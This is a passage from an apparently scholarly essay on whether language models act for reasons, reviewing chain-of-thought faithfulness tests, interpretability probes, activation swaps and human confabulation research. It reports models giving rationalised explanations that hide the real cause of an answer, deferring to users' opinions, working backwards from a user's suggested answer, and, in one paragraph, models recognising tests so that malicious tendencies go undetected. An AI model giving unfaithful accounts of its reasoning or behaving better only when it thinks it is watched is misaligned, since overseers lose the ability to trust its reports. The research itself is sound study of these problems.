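| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma had answered 86.5% of the school maths questions correctly, 74.8% of the general knowledge questions and 57.9% of the hard reasoning questions. It therefore followed its written steps more closely on tasks it found harder. Changed numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of the school maths chains but in 64.5% of chains on harder arithmetic, so the kind of error doesn't explain this pattern. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from examples of extended reasoning, was much harder to mislead.

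The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. When two people checked a random sample of Gemma's results, they found a rate of 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The three tasks still ranked in the same order. All three models are far smaller than the leading ones.

The landlord's question is easy, so these results suggest that a chain of thought about it might make little difference to the answer. The tenant's privacy could still have affected the answer. An adviser who finds a wrong date in her notes and still gives the right advice may have understood the case before she read them. Jia and Mu make a similar point, that a chain with no influence on the answer could still describe the underlying computation correctly.

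Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the contribution of each step without inserting errors. Let s be the question and the reasoning so far, and let a be the next step. Let V(s) be the probability that the model, continuing from s, reaches the final answer it originally gave. The step's contribution is then

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s).

They estimated these probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two remarks look equally important on the page, but one changed nothing, while the other led the model to find a mistake and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

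Du and colleagues also ran a moral test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, using 100 anecdotes whose writers an online community had strongly condemned. The model judged the writer not to be in the wrong in 37% of cases without a hint, and in 95% when given a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. Without the hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one reasoning step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points, but with the hint only 15% did. In most of the hinted cases, the verdict seems to have been settled before the model wrote any reasoning, although the reasoning still looked like deliberation.

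A consideration can play a part in a decision even when the sentence stating it has a contribution of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that works out a logical expression reliably. The model needs each intermediate result, but it would reach the same result from any starting point, so writing it down doesn't change the probability of the answer. The reason-tracker might likewise consider the tenant's privacy every time, in which case the sentence mentioning her privacy would contribute nothing.

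Readers can't easily tell which steps mattered either. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps in solutions to maths problems, and the best got about a ninth of the achievable score. Specially trained models got about half when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. A person who finds a chain of thought convincing may therefore be persuaded by sentences that had no effect on the answer.

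### Explanations as predictions

Most hint tests use suggestions the experimenter chose in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary requests. One language model flags something unexpected in another's responses, then edits the request in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function. When the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", the model misstated the function's output range in 26 of 30 responses. When they were called "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. The names "max" and "min" apparently led the model to a range that the arithmetic did not support.

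In another case, a user asked Qwen3-8B, with its chain of thought switched on, for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. When the experimenters moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. That is about 13%, close to the 14% expected if the model picked two shows at random. A bias against the last item might have hidden some effect of the show's fame, but fame was not enough to secure the choice.

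Chains of thought can also omit a cause without naming a false one. A user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, the reasoning didn't mention how the model would portray him. When the experimenters replaced his name with an invented one, the model described a peace-seeking leader only three times, so its knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request.

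Karvonen and colleagues then asked models to explain their behaviour. The explanations didn't help five other models predict how editing the request would change that behaviour. Training a model on the results of such experiments made it much better at predicting its own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same results predicted that behaviour just as well. The comparison therefore gave no evidence that the first model had information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn.

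### Training models to report causes

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the prediction test into a training method. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the version with the cue, and predicts the answer to the version without it.
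3. If the prediction is correct, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If not, the original model rewrites its reasoning to be explicit about the cue, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

A model could game a simpler method by blaming the cue every time. Hase and Potts therefore score the results by

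G = √(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of real influences that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of cases without influence that it correctly identifies. A model whose reasoning always blamed the cue would have a specificity of zero and so a score of zero.

Tests on two large models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, included questions about ethics and law. Training improved detection of the cues' influence by about 35 points. The method can also be applied to more general variations, such as asking the same question about a different substance, but on these the simulator's accuracy rose by only two points. Training on cues that favour an answer did not carry over to cues that count against one. This suggests that the models had learned to report a familiar kind of influence rather than whatever moved them.

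Karvonen and colleagues found that a model can easily learn to say a user's opinion influenced it without learning to tell when it did. They trained two models to explain their behaviour, then tested them on moral anecdotes to which the user had added an opinion. Before training, the models almost never cited the user's opinion. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B cited it in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B distinguished the two better, citing the opinion in 61% and 31% of cases respectively.

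Even a perfectly faithful report would not make a model act on moral reasons. Hase and Potts say that their method doesn't judge which evidence a model should rely on, and that a trained model may defer to supposed professors as much as before. If the method worked perfectly on the approval-seeker, the landlord would read, "No, because you seem to want a no." The explanation would be true, but the tenant's privacy would have no more influence on the answer than before.

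Training of this kind could still affect behavior indirectly. A model that has written "I am relying on the professor's opinion" might then check whether the professor could be wrong. To find out, researchers would have to measure, before and after training, how often cues change the answer and how often the reasoning reports it. If cues changed fewer answers after training, that would suggest the model had begun to discount them. If they changed just as many but the reasoning reported it more often, the training would have improved only the reports.

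Other people can use a faithful report even if the model can't. A tenant who learns that her landlord's impatience decided the answer can object to that, whereas a paragraph about emergencies would have led her to argue against the wrong reason.

### A missing reason and a misnamed one

An explanation can be unfaithful because the model had no reason of the relevant kind for its verdict, or because the model was moved by such a reason but reported something else. Only the first case supports the mimicry objection. In the second, the model misreports its reason, as Huckleberry Finn does, but it is not imitating someone who has reasons.

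The stated reason doesn't seem to have decided which show was picked. The show's fame seems to have had little effect, and its place on a list doesn't make it better material for a story. But the choice hardly needed a reason, since any two shows would have worked. It would be more worrying if the order of two sentences in the landlord's message decided whether he could enter.

The professor hint is different, because an expert's opinion is a good reason to believe something. If a model changes its answer because a Stanford professor disagrees with it, it may be responding to a normative reason for belief. Its mistake is to write a page of chemistry without mentioning the professor. Leaving a reason out of the explanation is not evidence that the model had no reason. A stolen answer key is also evidence about the correct answer, whether or not it is acceptable to use it. A model's own earlier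 answer is weaker evidence, since the model may have made the same mistake before.

Hint tests alone can't distinguish the two failures, because they vary only the hint. Suppose two models refuse the landlord, but often say yes when he adds that his letting agent approves. Both write about privacy and never mention the agent. Researchers then also vary whether the tenant has agreed. These invented figures give the probability of a "no" in each case.

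| | No remark, no consent | No remark, consent | Agent approves, no consent | Agent approves, consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The agent's approval lowers the probability of a refusal by 0.50 in both models when the tenant hasn't agreed, so a hint test would give them the same score. But the tenant's agreement makes a large difference to Model A's verdict, even after the agent's remark. Model A's explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the agent, but the privacy it cites does affect the verdict. The tenant's agreement makes almost no difference to Model B, so its account of its refusals is a rationalisation whether or not anyone mentions an agent.

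Most published faithfulness tests do not include this second comparison. They give good evidence that models' accounts of themselves are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about whether models have reasons, since a system with excellent reasons and no access to them could do just as badly on the tests.

The timing of a verdict can also mislead, because a chain of thought written after the model has decided can still give the real reason. If a model settles on "no" before it writes anything, and the tenant's privacy is what settled it, a chain that cites her privacy is true. A landlord who sees at once that he shouldn't walk in, and only later explains why to his brother, isn't rationalising. In the moral test by Du and colleagues, the chains are suspect because adding a hint changed so many verdicts, not merely because the verdicts came early.

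### Human confabulation

People also give false explanations of their actions without intending to deceive, which psychologists call confabulation. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known evidence in 1977. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people tended to choose those further to the right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right). Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

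Nisbett and Wilson also found that people explained their own behaviour in much the same way as outsiders who were only guessing. They concluded that people often work out a plausible cause from common beliefs about behaviour instead of observing the actual cause in themselves. These people resemble the trained models that could predict their own behaviour no better than another model could.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials secretly handed over the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps, and some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had,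 such as earrings.

Hall, Johansson and a colleague ran a similar experiment on moral opinions in 2012. They gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral principles and current issues, then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two statements the participants had already rated. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

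In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told 30 students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Only 20% said this was acceptable. An interviewer then challenged each reason the others gave, for instance by pointing out that there would be no children. Many abandoned their reasons but kept their verdict, and said they couldn't explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, with reasoning added afterwards.

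These experiments don't all support the same conclusion. The shoppers come closest to having no reason for their verdict, since nothing about the stockings favoured one pair. In the experiments with swapped photographs and altered questionnaires, people explained choices they had not made. This is strong evidence that people can invent explanations without noticing, but they may have had good reasons for their original choices. The students may have been responding to something they couldn't put into words. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that many people don't believe the siblings' behaviour is harmless, even though the story says it is. If so, they do have a reason, and the interviewer was wrong to dismiss it.

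Sandis objects more generally, in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons*, that psychologists have confused the reasons for which people act with other influences on their motivation. He thinks people often correctly name the considerations they acted on but don't know why those considerations struck them as reasons. A shopper may have chosen the right-hand pair because it seemed to have a finer knit. The pair's position would then explain why the knit seemed finer to her, but the knit would still be her reason.

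Someone could defend the model that picked *Phineas and Ferb* in the same way, by claiming that it chose the show for its fame and that the order of the list only made that fame stand out. An experimenter could test this by putting an obscure show first. If the model chose it just as reliably, fame would not have been its reason. The same test would work for the shoppers, who would probably have rejected a visibly torn pair on the right. If so, the stockings' quality affected their choices even though it could not decide between identical pairs.

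### Borg's defence of acting for reasons

*Acting for Reasons* (Borg, 2024) defends the common-sense view that people's beliefs and desires capture their reasons for acting and lie behind what they deliberately do. In an interview with Mölder (2025), published as *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, Borg says that adults typically act for the reasons they have, though not always, and not always properly.

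Part of her case is that the common-sense view makes successful predictions. She borrows an example from Jerry Fodor, in which a lecturer agrees by telephone to give a talk and says she will be on the three o'clock flight next Thursday. Her host can predict where she will be from this call alone, and she can predict that he will meet her. If they miss each other, the airline is probably to blame. Such coordination would be hard to explain if people's reasons had little to do with their actions.

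Borg also argues that relying on a mental shortcut, or heuristic, need not be irrational, though a habit that ignores reasons altogether would be. Someone who uses a rule of thumb and considers only limited evidence can still be responding to reasons, because a person with little time may need only enough evidence for a good enough decision. So an experiment in which a shortcut leads to a mistake doesn't show that the person had no reasons.

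Relying on a phrase is compatible with responding to reasons only if better evidence can override the phrase. Landlords who write "without notice" usually lack permission, so the phrase is some evidence about the tenant's interest, and a busy adviser might reasonably be suspicious on seeing it. But she would change her mind on reading that the tenant had begged the landlord to come, whereas the cue-follower would still refuse.

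Borg is wary of extending her view of people to language models. She accepts that the models' sentences are meaningful, but thinks we can't treat a system as a conversational partner unless we can assume that it mostly aims at the truth. She thinks a language model aims instead at what is predictable and likely to convince. This description fits pretraining better than later training, which often rewards correct answers. She also observes that a model will readily tell a user who objects that he is absolutely right. This is harder to dismiss, because an approval-seeker behaves that way.

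### Whether human error excuses the model

A model's unfaithful explanations don't by themselves show that no reason moved it, so one argument for the mimicry objection fails. People in the experiments on photographs and questionnaires also misreported their reasons, and it would be absurd to conclude from this that people have none.

But the comparison is not evidence that models have reasons. Our evidence that people usually act for reasons comes from cases like Fodor's airport meeting, not from what people say in shops. We need comparable evidence about models. We don't have evidence that the tenant's agreement affects the model's verdict, and the fact that people also confabulate doesn't provide it.

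Human error is a reason to trust unchecked explanations less, but it doesn't lower the standard for being moved by a reason. If position alone decided which stockings a shopper chose, their quality did not move her. The loss of trust applies to both people and models, though perhaps not equally, because people's reports about simple matters are often right. Someone who says she took an umbrella because of the dark clouds is probably not confabulating. Psychologists and researchers who plant hints design their experiments to produce mistakes, so the error rates they report tell us little about ordinary cases. Karvonen and colleagues found false and incomplete explanations in responses to ordinary requests, but they were searching for unexpected behaviour and don't estimate how common such explanations are.

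A false explanation can also become true later. In another study, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had been given the wrong photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again. The self-regulation Peters describes may therefore begin with a rationalisation, and a landlord who gave his tenant a false explanation may still feel bound by it.

Researchers could test a model for the same effect by asking it to justify refusing one landlord, then giving it a harder case in which privacy counts against the answer the new asker wants. They would compare its verdicts with those of a copy that had given no justification. If the justification made no difference to the next verdict, the tenant would gain nothing by reminding the model of it.

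## Evidence from inside the model

A model's answers and explanations don't directly show how it reached a verdict. But researchers with access to its network can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and let it finish the computation, which was not possible with the shoppers who chose between identical stockings.

Such experiments could show how the tenant's privacy influences a particular verdict inside the model. They could also identify a one-off accident, such as the "no" a model gave when its chain of thought ran out of space.

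### Reading a representation and changing it

While a transformer processes a message, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers updates the list. These numbers are the network's activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, so that pushing the activations along that direction makes the network compute as if the concept were more strongly present. To find out whether a model uses the tenant's agreement, researchers could proceed as follows:

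1. They write thousands of messages from landlords, in varied wording, with the tenant agreeing to the visit in half of them, and record the activations.
2. They train a probe to tell from the activations whether she has agreed, and check it on new messages.
3. They take a message in which she hasn't agreed and change the activations so that they represent her as having agreed, while leaving everything else as it was.
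4. They let the network finish, and compare the probability of a "no" with the original probability.
5. They repeat the experiment with random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might alter an answer.

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that these steps test. A representation must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the information that X and Y carry about each other as

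I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If half the tenants have agreed, the uncertainty is one bit, as with a coin toss. A probe that is right 95% of the time, and errs equally often in both directions, leaves about 0.29 bits. The activations must therefore carry at least 0.71 bits about her agreement.

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, as Yetman illustrates with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it represents only the streets, because only the information about the streets guides its user. Someone who systematically misreads the map will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Likewise, a model could represent the tenant's agreement accurately, use that representation every time, and still give terrible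 advice.

Millière and Buckner add a test for mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the network represented the subject as plural, and correcting this representation corrects the verb, the model had misrepresented the subject. The same test could explain why a model refuses a landlord's request even though his tenant has invited him in. If correcting a false representation of the tenant's wishes makes the model say yes, it had misread the message but would have responded to her agreement. If it had represented her wishes correctly, her agreement did not move it.

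### The three systems from the inside

Suppose probes can detect representations of the tenant's agreement, the phrase "without notice" and the landlord's hopes equally well in all three systems. The researchers then change these representations while each system processes the original message. The invented figures in the table show how much the probability of a "no" falls.

| Change to the representations | Reason-tracker | Cue-follower | Approval-seeker |
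|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant has agreed | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Phrase "without notice" is absent | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Landlord wants a yes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Tenant has agreed, landlord's hopes held fixed | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The cue-follower represents the tenant's agreement as accurately as the others do, but it doesn't use this information to reach its verdict. A researcher who stopped after training the probe would have found no difference between the three.

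Her agreement affects the approval-seeker's answer only by suggesting that the landlord wants a yes. Holding the model's representation of what he wants fixed therefore removes almost all of the effect, but in the reason-tracker the effect remains. The same experiment would show that the model the tenants' charity runs is an approval-seeker, without the researchers having to invent a reader who wants the wrong answer.

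Real experiments are harder to interpret. Changing the activations may produce a combination that no actual message would cause, and the network may malfunction in response. If the network stores the same information in several places, changing one of them may have no effect even though the information matters.

### Tracing a calculation

Circuit tracing works backwards from a model's answer to whatever produced it, so researchers don't have to choose a concept beforehand, as they do with a probe. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, approximated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a second network whose units tend to stand for recognisable things. They drew a graph of which units had influenced which, and checked parts of it by intervening in the original model.

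When the model added 36 and 59, one path approximated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare this mismatch to choice blindness in people.

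The model described its calculation falsely, but both paths in the calculation still responded to the numbers in the question. Likewise, a model could be responding to the tenant's privacy even if it weighs that privacy by a process quite unlike the one it describes.

In a more damaging case from the same paper, a user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the answer was therefore 4. The graph showed that it had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. Researchers observed this post hoc rationalisation directly, whereas in hint tests they have to infer it from changed answers. If the landlord mentioned that his letting agent had approved the visit, a model advising him might likewise settle on a yes and then describe the leak as serious enough to justify that answer.

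Jia and Mu accept that circuit tracing can distinguish rationalisation from faithful reasoning, but point out that it is laborious and covers only individual examples. It therefore can't show how often a model rationalises.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied many more answers in less detail. They asked when two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, settle on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They used two sets of questions, one that mostly tests recall and one made up of graduate-level science problems.

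Three methods predicted the model's final answer at each stage of its chain of thought. The first was a probe that used the model's activations. The second, forced answering, cut the chain short and made the model answer immediately. The third was a monitor, another language model that was given only the text so far and could respond that no answer was apparent yet.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor caught up later. On the science problems, accuracy started much lower and rose more gradually for all three methods. Boppana and colleagues measure the contrast by

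|Δprobe − Δmonitor|,

where each Δ is the rate at which a method's accuracy rises as the chain gets longer. The measure is near zero when the text reveals the answer as fast as the activations do. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science problems. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast, 0.435 against 0.227.

One question asked what "New World Order" had meant. The probe was more than 90% confident before the model wrote anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Much of this text seems to have been unnecessary. Taking the probe's prediction as soon as its confidence reached 95% preserved 97% of DeepSeek-R1's performance on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens.

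The paper also reports that moments of apparent doubt or sudden insight made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% of the steps in the others. These figures suggest that such moments are more common when the model's internal confidence shifts. They don't support the paper's claim that the moments occur almost exclusively then, since a model that has already settled on an answer may still write "wait".

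A probe that predicts the final answer doesn't show the reason for it. The probe would probably find an early "no" in all three of the landlord's systems, including the one moved by the tenant's privacy. To tell the systems apart, researchers would have to change the representation of her agreement before the "no" appears and check whether it still appears. Boppana and colleagues did not change any activations.

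Jia and Mu inserted errors into chains of thought and used probes to predict from Gemma's activations whether the model would follow them. The probes predicted this fairly well. But in 11,556 trials, pushing the activations along the direction a probe had found didn't change the model's behaviour. Pushing along eight directions at once changed its behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error.

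They also found that a probe's accuracy can be misleading. An early version was 99.9% accurate, partly because the automatic labels they had trained it on reflected which kind of error they had inserted. With better labels, the accuracy was 75.0%. Similarly, a probe meant to detect the tenant's agreement could instead detect cheerful messages.

### Concepts a model uses without writing them

The most extensive experiments of this kind come from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so. They started with the average

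J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the activation at a given layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. J describes how a small change in h typically affects what the model goes on to write. The average runs over a thousand texts, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them. Applying J to an activation gives a ranked list of words. About 25 such words are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

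Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears nowhere in the text, but it ranked high in the network's middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", and swapped the two values, leaving the rest unchanged. The answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swapping the values produced the answer matching the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

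The direction for "spider" might have included a little of "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that its last choice between A and B had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. Before it answered, words such as "repeat" or "switch" ranked high, depending on how the last choice had turned out. Swapping "repeat" and "switch" reversed the decision. This is closer to acting for a reason than counting legs is, because a good outcome is a reason to make the same choice again.

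Another experiment shows how a representation can be present without being used. Researchers gave a model eight passages, each with several tasks, and could read the name of the passage's language from the model's internal representations about equally well in every task. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

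A single representation can therefore determine one answer and have no effect on another. The cue-follower's representation of the tenant's agreement might determine its answer when it is asked whether she agreed, but have no effect on its verdict about whether the landlord may go in. Researchers therefore have to measure the representation's effect on the verdict itself.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether many different operations use the same representation. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the matching answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. If a similar test showed that one representation of privacy affected the model's advice about entering the flat, reading the post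 and putting a camera in the hallway, the model would have a common state behind many separate verdicts, which Block's table of stored answers lacks.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions to short phrases. This would limit such a study because a reason like "the tenant has not agreed to this visit" takes more than one token, even though "privacy" may well be a single token.

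### Moral considerations inside the network

Questions about legs, capitals and arithmetic are convenient for these experiments because everyone agrees on the right answer after a swap. Very few experiments on model internals concern moral reasons, and none of those described so far removed a moral consideration to see whether the model's moral verdict changed. Some of Gurnee and colleagues' other results come closer to such a test.

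In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the model was still reading the message, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" ranked high. When the dose was a standard 1,000 mg, "safe" ranked high instead. In the base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, "pain" ranked high for both doses. So later training seems to make the model assess the danger earlier. But this example shows only that the assessment was readable, and given the experiment with Spanish passages, we can't assume that it determined the advice.

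In another experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which people reasonably disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then made its reply begin with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. When they made the reply begin with a factual error, or with a choice that clearly didn't suit the person described, the model argued for the inserted answer only 3% of the time.

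Those arguments can't have been the model's reasons for the choice, because the experimenters had made the choice. The model behaved much like the people who defended opinions that a trick questionnaire had attributed to them. The reply contained no objection, yet the word "BUT" ranked high inside the network just after the inserted choice. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as an unvoiced objection. The word fits that interpretation, but the interpretation would be more convincing if strengthening the representation of "BUT" made the model object.

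A training experiment with Haiku 4.5 bears most directly on moral reasons. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted the model during ten thousand tasks with questions such as what the most honest action would be. They trained it to reply with short reflections based on Anthropic's written principles, but did not train its conduct in the tasks. Its conduct still improved in tasks without interruptions. After the training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" ranked high during the tasks, and removing the representations of these words largely undid the improvement.

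The researchers applied Kant's method to a network by removing a possible motive and checking whether the conduct remained. The result is good evidence that the representations helped cause the better behaviour. But they represent being ethical rather than the features of a situation that make an act right or wrong. Arpaly's extremist, Ron, also sincerely wants to do the right thing, and this leads him to spare Tamara for an irrelevant reason. To find out whether the model responds to the morally relevant features, researchers would have to change one, such as whether a user would be deceived, and see whether the model's conduct changed accordingly.

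Internal evidence can also improve behavioural tests. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes ranked high when a model was being tested for dangerous behaviour, and that removing these representations could bring out malicious tendencies the test had missed. Researchers could do the same with an agent that has always respected the tenant's privacy in simulations. If it opened her door after they removed its representation of being in a test, her privacy was not the reason for its earlier restraint.

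### Reports of internal states

If a model could report its own states reliably, researchers wouldn't need to trace every answer. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model could predict its own behaviour better than an outsider. In more direct tests of self-reports, researchers place a concept in the network's activations, so they know what a correct report would be.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in this way and asked models whether they noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models at this task, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word into a model's reply. The model usually said the word was an accident, but it was more likely to say the word was intended if Lindsey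 had also planted the matching concept in its earlier activations. Such reports depend partly on the network's earlier states, as an outside observer's guess would not, but tampering with those states can easily make the reports false.

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought, and wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected one. With no concept planted, the model was most likely to name an elephant. When they planted "lightning" while it was reading the user's message, it named lightning. The model reported the planted concept in most trials, and planting "lightning" did not make the word appear earlier in its reply. Because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, the experiment tests whether the model can identify a planted concept, not whether it would notice one unprompted.

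In both studies the models report a concept, but a person explaining a decision reports how a concept affected it. A model might correctly report that it is representing the tenant's privacy while the landlord's impatience determines its answer. The Spanish passages show that a concept can be available for reporting without affecting the task at hand. To report its reason accurately, a model would also need information about which of its representations determined its answer, and these experiments don't test whether models have that information.

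### Beliefs, understanding and parallel mechanisms

Philosophers disagree about what such findings allow us to attribute to a model. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to count as something like a belief. In Millière and Buckner's summary, the state must track the truth, cohere logically with other such states, be readable by the same method across different topics, and guide what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that current methods of measuring beliefs don't meet this standard.

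Their experiments show why coherence matters. Probes that had learned to identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence like those in an encyclopedia. Similarly, a probe for the tenant's agreement might be a cue-follower that responds to the word "agreed" and misclassifies "she has not agreed", whether or not the model is also a cue-follower.

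A state that met all four conditions would still be only a belief about the tenant. The system takes her privacy as a reason only if that belief also disposes it to stay out. Researchers could test for this disposition by changing the representation and checking whether the agent that operates her lock acts differently.

Beckmann and Queloz (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different forms of the same thing, as when a single direction represents privacy in messages about flats, letters and cameras. It understands the state of the world when it also keeps track of changing facts, such as whether the tenant has withdrawn her permission. It has principled understanding when it connects facts through a general mechanism instead of memorising them one by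 one. The third tier comes closest to what a functionalist needs, but an amoralist could reach it too, since someone can understand how privacy bears on many cases without caring about it.

Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise that language models often run several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. Some of these mechanisms may be general and others shortcuts. Millière and Buckner mention evidence that models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that other parts of the network override it when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

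Real models are therefore likely to be more complicated than the three systems in the landlord's example. In computing a single answer, one mechanism might respond to the tenant's agreement, a second to the phrase "without notice" and a third to the landlord's tone. Researchers could then say how much each contributed to the probability of a "no", but not that the model as a whole was moved by privacy or by a phrase. The same may be true of people, since a landlord can stay out partly because he respects his tenant and partly because he wants to watch football.

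Sekatskaya goes further, arguing that Gurnee and colleagues have decisively established that processes functionally analogous to human deliberation determine what models write. The experiments do show that hidden intermediate steps can determine answers to multi-step questions. But swaps failed in 30% of cases even for simple facts about animals and countries, and much ordinary writing continued normally when the researchers suppressed these representations. Deliberation also involves weighing considerations against one another, which the experiments hardly tested. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the representations share several functions with consciously accessible thoughts in humans.

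### Whether internal evidence could persuade a sceptic

This kind of evidence could change the mind of someone who thinks language models have learned only what justifications sound like. If changing the representation of the tenant's agreement changed the verdict in the right way across many unfamiliar cases, the model would have learned something about how much her agreement matters. If the change never had the right effect in those cases, the functionalist would have a serious problem.

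Those who think that models lack meaning have less reason to find this evidence persuasive. A follower of Searle can treat the network's representation of privacy as another symbol the system manipulates without understanding, and experiments can't refute this interpretation. Keshet would likewise object that the representation means nothing *for* the model, and he describes no internal finding that would count as evidence to the contrary.

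Objections about consciousness depend on which theory of consciousness is right. Dehaene and Naccache developed global workspace theory, according to which the brain only has to make something available to many processes at once, such as speech, memory and planning, for us to be conscious of it. Dehaene and colleagues therefore regard the Anthropic study as a landmark, although they list important differences between Claude and a person. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and unlike the brain's, its representations don't depend on signals that keep circulating.

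For anyone who thinks that a complete account of functions leaves out what experience feels like, these findings are not evidence about feeling. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this. They found that suppressing the most active of these representations made models describe their own experience in flat, mechanical language, but it had a similar effect when the models described other people's experiences, such as opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The representations therefore seem to help a model write about anyone's experience, so the effect is not evidence that the model has experiences itself.

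These sceptics can still accept negative results. If the landlord's impatience determined the answer, then the tenant's privacy didn't move the system, and people can agree on that without a theory of meaning or consciousness. A positive result can show that her privacy made the difference by a suitable route, but only someone who already thinks that being moved consists in such a route will take it as proof that the system was moved.
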